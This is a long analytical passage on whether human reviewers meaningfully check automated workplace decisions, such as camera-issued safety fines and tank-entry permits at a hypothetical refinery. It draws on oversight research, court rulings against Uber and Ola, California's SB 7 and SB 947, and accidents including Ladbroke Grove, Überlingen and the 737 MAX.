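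The size of the fine is also a poor guide to L. In a strict calculation of total costs, a $50 charge cancels out because the scaffolder loses what the refinery gains. That leaves the time spent disputing the charge, the damage to trust and the unfairness of punishing someone who did nothing wrong. Gaube and colleagues list unfair and degrading treatment as risks of AI systems, separate from technical failures.

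Averages also don't show who receives the wrongful fines. The rule gives the same result whether 98 false flags fall on 98 different people or on the same few workers who use the rest shelter every day. The second case seems clearly worse, and penalty points would make it worse still, because those workers could collect enough points to lose access to the site.

When a check on a work clearance is skipped, the refinery usually saves the money while the crew inside the tank bears the risk. The crew might reasonably object to a calculation that valued their lives at $10 million and rejected a $600 check, even if every number was right. Correct arithmetic doesn't settle whether such objections should override the calculation.

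Geifman and El-Yaniv point out that meaningful costs are often hard to set, and give the example of disengaging an autopilot. A site can avoid some of this difficulty by setting a maximum error rate instead of a price. It still has to choose the rate, but workers and managers may find it easier to discuss how many wrongful fines are acceptable than to put a dollar value on each one.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* recommends fixing such limits before the final test and not relaxing them after seeing the errors. A system that can't meet them does not qualify to work alone. If the refinery allowed at most 1% of fines to be wrong, even its better reviewer would exceed the limit, because about 5% of the fines that person approves are wrong. The refinery would have to correct its zone map, buy better cameras or stop issuing the fines.

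## What makes a human check more than a signature?

A signature is a real check only if the person signing could have refused, knew enough to judge whether to refuse, and would have refused if necessary. Courts and regulators apply similar tests. Several remedies could help reviewers meet these conditions, but researchers have tried few of them in workplaces like refineries.

### Four conditions

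*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) proposes four conditions for effective oversight. Causal power means being able to change the outcome. Epistemic access means knowing enough to recognise a risk and work out how to reduce it. Self-control means being able to choose an action and carry it out, which an exhausted or very bored person may be unable to do. Fitting intentions means wanting to do the job properly.

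The conditions come from combining philosophy, law, psychology and computer science, not from an experiment, and they do not specify how fully each condition must be met. They are still useful for identifying what is wrong with a particular check.

Suppose the refinery gives a safety officer two hours to clear 300 clips, or 24 seconds each. The officer's power depends on what the "reject" button does. If every rejected fine goes to a manager who routinely reinstates it, the button only seems to make a difference, and Sterz and colleagues call this a pseudo-option. The officer's knowledge is also limited, since 24 seconds is enough to see a bare head but perhaps not to find out whether the scaffolder was in a rest shelter. By clip 250, the officer may have stopped paying attention. If the officer's bonus depends on emptying the queue, the officer's intentions are doubtful too.

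A permit issuer who never visits the tank has only the information the software provides. The issuer can keep everyone out by refusing to sign, and may be alert and anxious to keep the crew safe, but can't see from an office that someone has shut the wrong valve.

More time would therefore help the officer a great deal but would hardly help the issuer, who needs to see the tank in person. An issuer who has to get the plant running again by Friday can also have intentions that conflict with careful checking. Sterz and colleagues describe a similar conflict for a recruiter who must hire the best candidates while watching for unfairness.

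### What courts and regulators look for

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on whether Uber's staff had really reviewed its decisions to deactivate drivers for alleged fraud. Uber said that a risk team in Kraków had investigated each case by hand. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023* summary of the case, nobody had contacted the drivers or heard their side, and Uber had not shown that the team's work was much more than symbolic. The court had no example of the team speaking to a temporarily blocked driver before deciding whether to make the block permanent, and no figure for how often this happened. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) describes the ruling as a rejection of Uber's "human in the loop" defence.

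A lower court accepted Uber's account in 2021, but the appeal court found that having a review team was not enough. A refinery in the same position would need evidence of what its supervisor did in each case.

The court ruled on Ola, another ride-hailing company, on the same day. According to WageIndicator's April 2023 note on that case, drivers wanted information about a "fraud probability score" and an "earning profile". The court treated calculating fraud scores as automated decision-making too. A refinery that scored scaffolders for reliability and used the scores to decide whom to invite back might need a real check on the scores as well as on each fine.

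The rulings also gave drivers a right to learn which factors the companies had considered and roughly how much weight each carried (Metikoš, *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, 2023). Uber and Ola could not use trade secrets to withhold everything. Uber did not fully comply, and by October 2023 it owed €584,000 in penalties, at €4,000 a day, according to WageIndicator's *October 2023* (2023).

The Dutch data protection authority has separately fined Uber over driver suspensions and deactivations between 2018 and 2022. The authority says computers sometimes permanently deactivated drivers with low ratings, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands data protection authority fines Uber*. Uber says it never automated permanent deactivations.

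European guidance on Article 22 of the GDPR requires a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision. In a passage quoted by Zwenneblog (2022), the guidance adds that a decision is not solely automated if a person reviews it and takes other factors into account. An officer who sees only a cropped clip and the words "no hard hat" has few other factors to consider. The zone map and the scaffolder's explanation would give the officer more.

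Britain's new rules on automated decisions have applied since 5 February 2026 (Erskine-Fox, *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*). The data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published draft guidance on them in March, and the consultation closed on 29 May (ICO, 2026). In practice, the test is active and genuine involvement by someone who can influence the decision before it takes effect and has authority to change it, according to Chambers' legal summary, *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. A supervisor who could cancel fines before midnight but never opens the list would fail this test. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) cites evidence that organisations implement meaningful involvement inconsistently.

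A nominal reviewer can leave a worker worse off than no reviewer. Wilson and colleagues point out that some GDPR rights apply only to solely automated decisions, which gives companies a reason to claim that a human took part. Metikoš criticises the Amsterdam court for limiting the right to an explanation to such decisions, since software may be crucial to a decision that a person formally makes. If the refinery's supervisor taps "approve" and a court accepts the tap as a human decision, the scaffolder could lose the right to learn how the system reached its result.

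### Changing how the reviewer works

Reviewers who judge a case before seeing the software's answer are less likely to over-rely on it, but Sterz and colleagues report that people are less willing to accept a system that requires this. For a fine, the reviewer could record where the worker is and what is on their head before the screen shows the alleged violation. A permit issuer could write down the valve positions and gas readings at the tank before opening the software's checklist.

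Raw evidence helps only if the reviewer can find it. Gaube and colleagues argue that monitoring gets worse when the relevant signs are hidden, delayed or scattered across several systems. The officer should therefore see the uncropped clip, the seconds before it, the zone boundary and the list of exceptions on one screen. Showing the uncropped clip conflicts with privacy, because the crop that hides the rest shelter also hides bystanders. One compromise is to blur other people's faces and leave the surroundings visible. At the tank, a photograph of each lock with its tag number is better than a green tick, though it shows only what the photographer chose to include.

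Some facts don't appear in any picture, and the quickest way to get them is to ask the worker. The medical review officer's interview with a driver serves this purpose. A refinery could send the scaffolder the clip and allow two days for a reply before deciding. It should not treat silence as an admission, because a worker who has left the site may never have opened the message. For a permit, the issuer could ask the fitter who isolated the tank to point to the valves. The case for these hearings rests on long practice and on the mistakes they can correct. There don't seem to be any trials measuring how many wrongful site penalties they prevent.

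When a second reviewer is added as a safeguard, each reviewer may leave the work to the other. Gaube and colleagues found a risk of this kind between two people who were both formally in charge when they applied their oversight framework to a hiring system. Hospital double-checks have a similar weakness when the second nurse goes along with the first. The two reviewers should therefore decide separately, with a third person settling disagreements, as in Victoria's road camera checks. This doubles the staff time, so it makes more sense for site bans than for $50 charges.

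Workload may matter more than any of these arrangements. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave specialists in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 exam answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's typical mistakes or concentrate on borderline grades. The study recorded what participants thought of their approaches, so it doesn't show which approach caught the most errors.

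A refinery that allows only two hours for 300 clips needs more reviewers or fewer flags. It could also set a minimum time for each clip, but the officer may look at a phone until the time is up. A limit on the number of cases per shift is harder to evade. No published experiment seems to have established the right limit for site clips, so a refinery would have to find its own by testing how accuracy changes with workload.

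Better software may make oversight work more bearable. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz et al., 2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed conversations between an AI learning assistant and 159 statistics students. Each tutor had to comment on at least five conversations a week. The tutors found the work repetitive and didn't know whether their comments made any difference.

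In the ninth week the researchers changed the interface and used the tutors' earlier comments to revise the assistant's instructions. Tutors could now filter and save conversations, share them with colleagues, message students and receive feedback on their own comments. They liked the filter and the contact with colleagues, and all but one reported a greater sense of mastery afterwards. But they still doubted that their comments mattered. Their doubt was reasonable, because the researchers had used the comments to update the assistant only once.

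The study had eight participants and didn't measure how many errors they caught, so it can't show that a better interface improves checking. It does suggest that the officer at the refinery should hear what happened after a rejection, for example that someone corrected the zone map. The filter is riskier for fines, because an officer who can choose the interesting clips could skip dull ones that can still cost someone a day's pay.

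### Test cases in the queue

Airports have long tested baggage screeners during normal work. Software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag. Whether or not the screener reports it, a message then explains that it was a test. The airport gets a record of how often each screener catches a known threat.

The tests may also improve performance. In laboratory experiments published in 2007, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people searching for rare objects missed fewer of them after short bursts in which the objects were common and the computer told them whether they were right. The benefit could be smaller during a full shift at an airport, which the experiments did not reproduce.

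A refinery could test an officer by planting clips known to be false flags, taken from cases that workers won on appeal. If it planted three a day for 20 days and the officer caught 30 of the 60, the true catch rate for such clips would probably be between 38% and 62%. That is precise enough to show that the check is weak, but not to compare two officers whose catch rates differ slightly.

The planted clips have to resemble real ones, including difficult cases such as a true violation attached to the wrong name. If they all come from last summer, the officer will learn to spot them by the weather. Some should show violations that deserve a fine, since an officer could otherwise score perfectly by rejecting everything. The software must also prevent test clips from leading to real fines.

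The refinery could test the issuer by hanging a lock on the wrong valve of a tank that stays locked throughout the exercise, then seeing whether the issuer notices. This also tests whether the issuer goes to look. Planting a false entry in a live permit would be reckless, because a crew could enter bad air if the issuer missed it.

### What a low override rate can hide

Many companies can easily count how often reviewers overrule the software, but the number is hard to interpret because it depends on the software as well as the reviewer. If a share *p* of flags is correct, and the reviewer rejects a share *d* of the false flags and *m* of the correct ones, the override rate is (1 − *p*)*d* + *pm*. Very different values of *p*, *d* and *m* can give the same rate, as in these two invented sites with 300 flags each.

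| | Good software, careful reviewer | Poor software, idle reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 291 | 210 |
| False flags | 9 | 90 |
| False flags rejected | 8 | 9 |
| Correct flags rejected | 3 | 2 |
| Override rate | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| Wrongful fines issued | 1 | 81 |

Planting clips with known false flags would quickly distinguish the careful reviewer from the idle one. Out of 20, the careful reviewer would catch about 18 and the idle one about two. The refinery could also have someone re-examine a random sample of approved fines without seeing the first decision. In a sample of 50 from each reviewer, the idle reviewer's approvals would include about 14 wrongful fines, while the careful reviewer's would most likely include none.

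A high override rate is no better evidence of care. A reviewer who rejects a random 10% of clips will, on average, reject 10% of the false flags and 10% of the correct ones. The refinery needs to know both the share of false flags a reviewer rejects (*d*) and the share of correct flags they reject (*m*). A good reviewer has a high *d* and a low *m*.

Time records are easier to collect but can only reveal obvious neglect. They would expose an officer who approves 300 clips in ten minutes, but an officer who takes five hours may have checked the clips carefully or may have spent much of that time away from the desk.

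The refusal rate is even less informative for permits. If one in 10,000 jobs passed by the software is unsafe, an excellent issuer and a useless one will both approve almost everything. The refinery should check whether the issuer visited the tank, and have a second person inspect the isolation on a random sample of signed permits before anyone enters.

### Who takes the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The operator, as the nearest person, takes the blame for a system they had little control over, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

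A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 shows how hard it can be to decide how much control someone had. One of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian while the safety driver was looking at her phone. Federal investigators blamed the driver's inattention but also criticised Uber for doing too little to prevent it. She could have braked, but Uber had given her a job in which most people's attention would eventually drift. Prosecutors did not charge the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

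Software can also change how responsible people feel. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people monitor a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Each emergency had six possible actions, and a simulated AI let participants choose from all six, four, two or only one, depending on their group. In the last emergency, the drone crashed whatever they did. Participants with only one option felt less responsible than the others, but having two, four or six options made no significant difference. The one-option group also made the most accurate decisions, because the AI allowed them only the correct action in the first nine emergencies.

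Participants could reject any action, but they did so in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because rejection could not save the drone. An officer whose only practical option is "approve" is in much the same position. The experiment measured feelings among people with no professional duty and no real drone at stake. It didn't test whether people who feel less responsible check less carefully, though refinery managers would be unwise to assume they check just as carefully.

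Software can still safely remove some choices. For example, it can block approval of a permit that has no gas test while leaving the issuer to decide whether to approve or refuse each complete permit.

According to Sterz and colleagues, a person is morally responsible for preventing a harm only if they had the power, knowledge and self-control to do so. Several people can meet these conditions at once and share the responsibility. Sterz and colleagues warn against treating these conditions as a legal test, but they are a reasonable way to divide the blame at the refinery.

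The vendor should answer for undisclosed weaknesses, such as a detector that often mistakes grey hoods for bare heads. The employer should answer for the zone map, the workload and the reviewer's authority. The reviewer should answer for what they did with the evidence and time available. If the hood is obvious in the clip and the officer had a minute to look but approved the fine in a second, the officer shares the blame. If the officer had 300 clips to review in two hours, the employer bears most of the blame. Similarly, a permit issuer who didn't visit the tank has a fairly good excuse if they had forty permits to sign before seven in the morning, but a poor one if they had time to go.

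This division works only if reviewers can say no without suffering for it. Sterz and colleagues note that accountability can make people more attentive, but that someone who must report every override may let an output stand if they think they couldn't explain rejecting it. The refinery should therefore ask for a short reason whether the reviewer approves or rejects.

### What to write down

A record made during the check best protects a careful reviewer, and it would give a court the evidence that Uber lacked. It would also help a California employer show that a person had corroborated a penalty under SB 947. The table lists what the record should contain.

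| Entry | Fine for a missing hard hat | Permit to enter the tank |
|---|---|---|
| Software's output | The flag, its confidence score and the software version | Each condition marked as met, and the record behind it |
| Reviewer's first judgement | What the reviewer saw before the alleged violation appeared | Valve positions and gas readings noted before opening the checklist |
| Evidence examined | The full clip, the zone map in force that day and any exceptions | Lock and tag numbers, where in the tank the tester sampled, and the meter's last calibration |
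| Identity | How the system named the worker and how the reviewer confirmed it | The people at the opening, matched to the names on the permit |
| What others said | The worker's explanation, or the attempts to get one | Answers from the fitter, the gas tester and the crew |
| Decision | Upheld or rejected, and the fact that settled it | Cleared or refused, the reason and the expiry time |
| Working conditions | Reviewer's name and authority, time spent and cases handled that shift | Issuer's name and qualifications, time at the tank and permits handled that shift |
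| Afterwards | When the penalty took effect, any appeal and any similar cases reopened | Handovers, suspensions, changes in conditions and closure |

The software can fill in most of this because it already has the time, the map and the number of cases. The reviewer only has to add what they saw and heard, and why they made their decision. For the scaffolder, the reviewer might write, "Rejected. Worker was in the rest shelter, which the zone map doesn't show. Map corrected and eleven earlier flags reopened." For the tank, they might write, "Refused at 07:40. Lock 7 is on the wrong valve."

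## Should every such decision wait for a person?

Requiring every automated decision to wait for a person would be too broad, because some decisions are useful only if they take effect at once. If the gas alarm at the refinery's tank needed a supervisor's approval before ordering the crew out, the crew might die before the approval came. The case for waiting is much stronger for decisions to fine the scaffolder or let the crew in. Supporters of a general requirement mostly argue that reviewers correct errors, that someone must answer for the decision, and that no machine should punish a person by itself.

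### Do reviewers correct enough errors?

The argument that people should review these decisions to catch errors holds only if the software makes mistakes that matter, the reviewer catches a useful share of them, and the reviewer prevents more harm than they cause by rejecting good decisions and adding delay.

Current cameras clearly make mistakes that matter, and whether a reviewer catches them depends largely on having information the software lacks. In an example from National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* (2026), software uses timecards to label an employee a chronic absentee, but a human reviewer opens the personnel file and finds that the employee was on protected leave. A reviewer who had only the timecards would probably have agreed with the software, much as a supervisor with a cropped clip would miss the rest shelter.

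The premise about harm is weaker than supporters tend to assume. The losses from wrongly refusing 3% of safe jobs can exceed the benefit of the check, as the earlier arithmetic shows. The argument therefore supports checks only in particular places, and it will weaken if the software improves. A permanent requirement needs a reason that doesn't depend on error rates.

### Who answers for the decision?

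The argument from accountability rests on two premises: that someone must answer for every decision that can hurt people, and that this person must have approved it beforehand. The first is hard to dispute, and managers seem to find that accountability lacking. ITPro's *California bans firing by 'robo boss'* (2026) cites an OECD survey in which two-thirds of managers worried about the effect of algorithmic management on workers, particularly about who is accountable for wrong decisions.

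But someone can be accountable for a decision without approving it beforehand. An employer, for example, is accountable when a scaffold collapses. The manager who switches on automatic fines could be accountable for all of them, provided that the manager can explain a fine, refund it and change the system. A supervisor with 300 clips to clear is a worse person to hold accountable, because the supervisor may end up taking the blame for the manager's choices.

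Requiring a signature at the tank also gives the signer a motive to check the work. An issuer who knows the crew and could face prosecution has a strong reason to look at the valves before anyone climbs in, much more than a manager who approved the permit software last year.

### Punishment by a machine alone

Even if the refinery's cameras never made a mistake, many people would object to software dismissing a scaffolder with no person involved. The California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored SB 947, the state's new law on automated discipline. In a press release from the office of Sen. McNerney, the bill's author, the federation appealed to the "dignity of work."

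One defense of this intuition starts from the philosopher Joel Feinberg's 1965 essay "The Expressive Function of Punishment." Feinberg argued that punishment expresses condemnation, while a penalty such as a parking ticket does not. If condemning someone requires being able to understand what they did, listen to their excuse and decide not to blame them, software can impose a penalty but can't properly punish anyone.

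This argument is weak for a $50 charge, which resembles a parking ticket, but stronger for a record that marks someone as an unsafe worker. Dismissing a scaffolder for endangering colleagues surely expresses blame too, although Feinberg counted sackings as mere penalties.

If the argument is right, a supervisor who taps "approve" without looking doesn't satisfy it, because the scaffolder needs someone to consider their explanation. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, similarly criticises research on human oversight for usually concentrating on the professional using the system. Ji asks instead whether the person being judged has room to understand, question and reshape the decision. The paper is mainly about choices that shape a whole life, such as a career, so it applies more to a dismissal than to a penalty point.

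Some workers might prefer a machine to decide. A scaffolder may trust a camera more than a foreman who dislikes him, and in the European Commission's experiment, recruiters and bankers favoured applicants of their own nationality. For small penalties, it may therefore be enough to give workers the right to ask for a human decision. Dismissal is different, because a worker who is afraid to ask for a hearing could lose their job without one.

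This reasoning doesn't apply to the crew at the tank, because a clearance involves no blame. The case for a human check there has to rest on errors and accountability.

### Green's objection

Green (2021) examined 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms and objected to the whole approach. The evidence suggests that people mostly can't spot and correct an algorithm's faults, although the policies assume they can. The policies also make flawed tools look acceptable. An agency can buy a bad system, add a reviewer and claim to have dealt with the risk, while it and its supplier avoid responsibility for the harm.

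Green proposes making the institution, rather than the individual reviewer, the main safeguard. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for the decision in question and show evidence that any planned human oversight will work. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process, and the agency could proceed only with approval.

For the refinery, this would mean testing the cameras and the reviewers before the first fine. A good trial would include the rest shelter and measure how many false flags a supervisor removes at the planned workload. But a private refinery has no voters. The nearest equivalents are a labour inspectorate, a union or a joint safety committee, and each would have little influence unless it could refuse the system.

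Mitchell and colleagues cite Green and agree that overseers often can't do what the rules expect, but they want developers and employers to redesign the oversight work rather than abandon it. They recommend pauses at important points, training in recognising fatigue, rotation between tasks and practice that preserves people's skills. They also argue that testing before deployment can't anticipate everything an AI agent may do. That is a good reason not to rely entirely on advance approval, although a hard hat detector is far more predictable than a general-purpose agent. They argue for their remedies but don't test whether these would make reviewers catch more errors.

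Another reply is that Green's evidence may be too pessimistic for the simplest fines. Much of the research concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, which nobody can check when the decision is made. A supervisor can see whether a worker is wearing a helmet, so the objection applies more strongly to a permit issuer working from an office.

Institutional approval can also become a formality. Ministers backed Robodebt despite early legal doubts. Green could answer that this approval was given in private, and that public review might have exposed the faulty averaging. That seems plausible, but it depends on someone having the time and expertise to read the documents.

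Green's proposal allows a human check but puts the burden of proof on whoever claims that the check works. A refinery could meet that burden for some decisions and not for others.

### What software could do better alone

The first argument for letting software act alone is speed. Stopping work quickly can save lives, but a fine is much less urgent, because the refinery can warn the scaffolder immediately and decide on the penalty the next day. Faster clearances save money. If five cleaners wait 40 minutes for a supervisor, the refinery pays for more than three hours of idle time.

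Software also applies the same threshold to the foreman's friend as to a stranger. But if the zone map is wrong about the shelter, the software fines everyone in it.

Coverage is a better argument for automatic fines, because there are few inspectors. In recent years, OSHA and its state partners have had roughly 1,850 inspectors for more than eight million workplaces, or about one for every 4,300. Cameras could watch small sites that an inspector might not visit for decades. But most of that benefit comes from finding violations and warning people, which a site can do without automatic fines. If cameras flag more violations than reviewers can handle, the site could send warnings for first breaches and keep its reviewers for repeated or serious ones.

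In the long run, the most important argument may be that software could become better than its reviewers. The 2024 meta-analysis found that adding a person tended to make results worse when the AI alone was more accurate. A law that permanently requires a human decision could then lead to more wrongful fines than letting the software decide alone.

Before dropping the supervisor's check on fines, a refinery should compare results with and without it. It could send a random half of its flags to a supervisor and record the other half as if they had become fines, without charging anyone. An investigator who didn't know which half a case came from would then speak to the worker and visit the spot. If the unreviewed half contained no more wrongful fines and kept more of the correct ones, the check would be adding cost without reducing harm. The result would hold only for that software, zone map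 and kind of penalty, so the refinery would need to keep auditing and repeat the trial after major changes.

Such evidence is much harder to get for clearances, because it would be unethical to send crews into tanks that may be unsafe as a test. The software could record its decision before the supervisor visits the tank, but comparing the two decisions would not reveal an error that both made. An audit of whole clearances would need about 30,000 error-free cases, so a site might drop only the manual check of training certificates and keep sending someone to check the valves.

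Dropping a check may also be hard to undo. Mitchell and colleagues cite Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation", in which a system takes over more of the work and operators lose the skills they need to step in. If the refinery's issuers stop visiting tanks for five years, the refinery may have nobody left who can tell when the software is wrong.

### When waiting or overriding did harm

Railways have used both approaches. On 5 October 1999, a commuter train passed a red signal at Ladbroke Grove in London and hit an express, killing 31 people. The commuter train had a warning system that sounded a horn, then applied the brakes unless the driver pressed a button. The horn was the same for yellow and red signals, so drivers pressed the button many times on a normal journey. The driver also pressed it at the red signal, and the train kept going.

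Automatic train protection would have stopped the train regardless of what the driver acknowledged. The operator had considered fitting it but decided the cost outweighed the benefit. Acknowledging had become a habit through frequent repetition, and a supervisor who has approved 300 clips faces the same danger.

Britain later installed a simpler system that brakes trains automatically at many signals. In March 2015, a steam-hauled charter train braked automatically near Wootton Bassett because the driver had not acknowledged a warning in time. The crew should have stopped and called the signaller, but they isolated the equipment to release the brakes, which also disabled the protection at later signals. The train then passed a red signal and stopped across a junction that an express had just used. Nobody was hurt, but the two trains avoided a collision only by luck.

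On the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in April 2010, gas detectors warned the crew on the bridge but did not shut down the engines automatically. The crew did not trigger the emergency shutdown before gas reached the engines, which were a likely source of ignition. Eleven people died. An automatic shutdown would not have prevented the blowout, and something else might have ignited the gas, but it would have removed one obvious danger without waiting for someone to decide in an emergency.

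Some safety decisions in American coal mines don't wait for a person. Federal rules require methane monitors on certain mining machines to give a warning when methane reaches 1% and to cut the machine's power at 2%. The monitor must also cut the power if it isn't working properly, so that the machine doesn't run unprotected.

The Überlingen collision shows what can happen when a person overrules a system that has better information. On 1 July 2002, a passenger jet and a cargo jet were approaching each other at the same height over southern Germany. The air traffic controller, who was alone and covering two workstations, noticed late and told the passenger crew to descend. Seconds later, the passenger jet's collision-avoidance system signalled its crew to climb, and the cargo jet's system signalled its crew to descend. The passenger crew followed the controller and the cargo crew followed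 their system, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

The two aircraft's collision-avoidance systems had coordinated their instructions, and the controller didn't know what those instructions were. International rules at the time were also unclear about whether a crew should follow the system or the controller. Regulators later stated explicitly that pilots must obey the system if the two conflict. Once the danger has passed, the controller takes charge again.

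Pilots flew both aircraft throughout, so this is weaker evidence for full autonomy than it may seem. It does support deciding in advance who has priority, since a crew with a few seconds to act can't settle that themselves.

### The 737 MAX and the faulty sensor

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which killed 346 people in October 2018 and March 2019, support the opposite view. A flight-control function called MCAS relied on one of the aircraft's two sensors for the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. When that sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS pushed the nose down, and it did so again after the pilots countered it.

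Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manuals before the first crash, and its safety analysis assumed that crews would recognise the problem and respond within seconds. On the second aircraft, the crew switched off the electric controls for the tail, as Boeing had advised after the first crash, but could not move the tail enough by hand at that speed. They switched the electric controls back on, and MCAS activated again. Boeing relied on people as the safeguard without establishing that they could do the job, which is very close to Green's objection.

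Comparing what happens when the machine is wrong is more useful than concluding from Überlingen that people should obey it, or from the MAX that they should be able to overrule it. Braking a train for no reason delays it by a few minutes, but an aircraft may hit the ground if the machine wrongly puts it into a dive. Engineers use the term "safe state" for a condition in which a system can wait without causing harm. A stationary train is usually in one, but an aircraft in flight can't simply stop.

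The revised MCAS compares readings from both sensors, acts only once for each event and can't push the nose down harder than the pilots can pull it up. A site that gives software control of a crane should look for the same features, so that one bad reading can't start a dangerous movement and the operator can always regain control.

### Stop automatically, restart with a person

These cases suggest that software may stop work at once, but a person should authorise the restart and any penalty. European machinery law already contains part of this rule. Releasing an emergency stop must not restart the machine, but only allow someone to restart it.

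At the tank, a low oxygen reading would trigger an order for the crew to leave, and the opening would lock once they were out. An entry supervisor would then have to find the cause and sign off before anyone went back in. A camera that detected the scaffolder without a hard hat under a moving load could stop the crane if that was safe, but a supervisor would decide on the penalty points later.

Under the rule, people make the decisions they have time to make. Nobody can properly review a gas reading while five cleaners are breathing the gas, but once the cleaners are outside, the supervisor can spend half an hour on the reading.

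If the tank alarm stops work twice a day and the air is almost never bad, the supervisor will expect the next alarm to be false too. The supervisor will then restart work as automatically as the driver pressed the button at Ladbroke Grove. People may also disable the alarm. A superintendent at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia later admitted having a methane monitor rewired in early 2010 so that a cutting machine could keep running. An explosion at the mine that April killed 29 miners, although investigators did not blame that monitor.

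Better sensing can reduce false stops without making the alarm less sensitive. Many plants fit three detectors and stop work when any two agree. If each detector has a 1% chance of a false alarm on a given day, and their faults are unrelated, the chance that at least two give one is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³. This is about 0.03%, or one day in 3,400. The same calculation applies to missed gas, so the system also works when one detector fails to respond. Using three detectors doesn't help if someone calibrated them all wrongly, or mounted them all near the top of a tank when the gas collects at the bottom.

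The restart should also require new evidence, such as a reading from a separate meter, instead of a tap on "resume". No single person on the shift should be able to disable the alarm, and the site should treat repeated false stops as a fault to repair.

Suppose a turnstile locks out a scaffolder at seven because the office hasn't uploaded a training record, and the office opens at nine. At $30 an hour, the scaffolder loses $60 in pay, which is more than the $50 charge for a missing hard hat that a person would have had to confirm. Unless workers are paid for the wait, an employer could use the gate to punish them and claim it was for safety.

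A site could pay workers during every automatic lockout, as American employers must when they take a driver off duty over an unverified drug test. This would give the employer a reason to fix false lockouts quickly, but also a reason to make the gate less sensitive. The safety officer should therefore set the gate's sensitivity, rather than the manager whose budget covers the lockout pay. If the refinery locks out a scaffolding firm's worker by mistake, the contract between them should require the refinery to pay for the lost time.

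An automatic shutdown can itself be dangerous. The Deepwater Horizon used its engines to hold its position over the well, which was a reason not to shut them down automatically. A false shutdown could have let the rig drift while still connected. The tank has a smaller version of the same problem. If a gas alarm cuts all the power, it may stop the fan that brings in fresh air and turn off the lights the cleaners need to find the way out.

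Designers therefore have to work out the safe state before they automate the stop. At the tank, the fan and lights stay on, the pipes stay isolated and the crew can always open the exit from inside. A crane carrying a load over people may need to move the load away from them before stopping. Where the safe action depends on the situation, the software should sound the alarm and leave the next step to a trained operator, even though some operators will react too slowly.

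**Routine permits.** A strict version of the rule would also require a signature before someone could repaint a handrail at ground level. Suppose the software misses a problem in one such job in 100, each missed problem causes an average loss of $2,000, and a supervisor would catch half of them. By the earlier clearance rule, a check is worth at most $10, less than the $15 a visit costs. It could also do harm by taking the supervisor away from the tank.

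Software could clear a job by itself if the worst likely outcome is minor and the software can verify the conditions directly. Similarly, a turnstile that refused an expired training card can open by itself when the valid record arrives. European machinery law also allows automatic restarts where they don't create a hazard. Repainting a handrail is usually a minor job, but not if the handrail is beside a vent that releases toxic gas, so a competent person should decide which jobs and places qualify and visit a sample of them.

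The revised rule is more complicated but still useful. Software may stop work wherever a safe state exists, workers keep their pay while they wait, and a person authorises penalties and any restart that could seriously hurt someone. A suspended charge and a good appeal process may replace the prior check for small charges between companies, or for small fines where the law allows them.

### What unions, employers and legislators want

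The California dispute was mostly about how much a law should cover, and few people openly argued that software should dismiss workers by itself. The legislature passed the first version, SB 7, in September 2025. Lorena Gonzalez, president of the state's union federation, said lawmakers could not let "robo-bosses" go unchecked, according to Law360's *Calif. Legislators OK Requiring Oversight Of Workplace AI*.

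The California Chamber of Commerce led the opposition. Its letter to the governor, *SB 7 (McNerney) Employment* (2025), objected that the bill covered even simple scheduling software and would produce so many notices that they would lose their value. Builders' associations also signed it. The letter said that notices should be required only for consequential decisions, such as termination or discipline, made with little or no human involvement. This accepts that automated discipline deserves special treatment, but it asks for a notice rather than a human decision.

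Another complaint in the letter was that a company would have to investigate before dismissing a contractor, even if someone alleged unsafe behaviour. On a building site, that would be a serious problem only if the company had to let the contractor keep working in the meantime. Under the stop-and-restart rule, the company could remove the contractor from the hazard immediately and decide about the contract after hearing both sides.

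In his *Veto Request* (2025), state senator Steven Choi objected that SB 7 also regulated decisions in which a person was already involved. His objection is reasonable if that person really decides, but exempting all such decisions would let an employer escape the law by adding someone who approves everything.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 7 in October 2025. In his veto message, he shared the concern about automated discipline but criticised the bill's "unfocused notification requirements" on harmless tools (California State Senate, *Governor's Vetoes*, 2025). He also objected to its limits on using customer ratings and wanted to see first how well forthcoming privacy regulations worked. CalChamber (2025) welcomed the veto and asked for a "targeted approach". The bill's author, Jerry McNerney, disagreed with the governor but promised a new proposal that would keep humans in the loop "without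 undue burdens on businesses" (Elletson, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*, 2025).

SB 947, which Newsom signed in September 2026, was narrower than SB 7. According to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, SB 7 would also have covered hiring, promotion and job assignments, required notice before an employer used most systems, and protected independent contractors. SB 947 kept the human check on discipline and dismissal but dropped these provisions, so it does not protect a genuinely self-employed scaffolder. According to TechRadar's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026), Newsom now said that the state had to do more "in the absence of federal leadership". His signature is consistent with his veto of SB 7, since he had mainly objected to the parts that the legislature removed.

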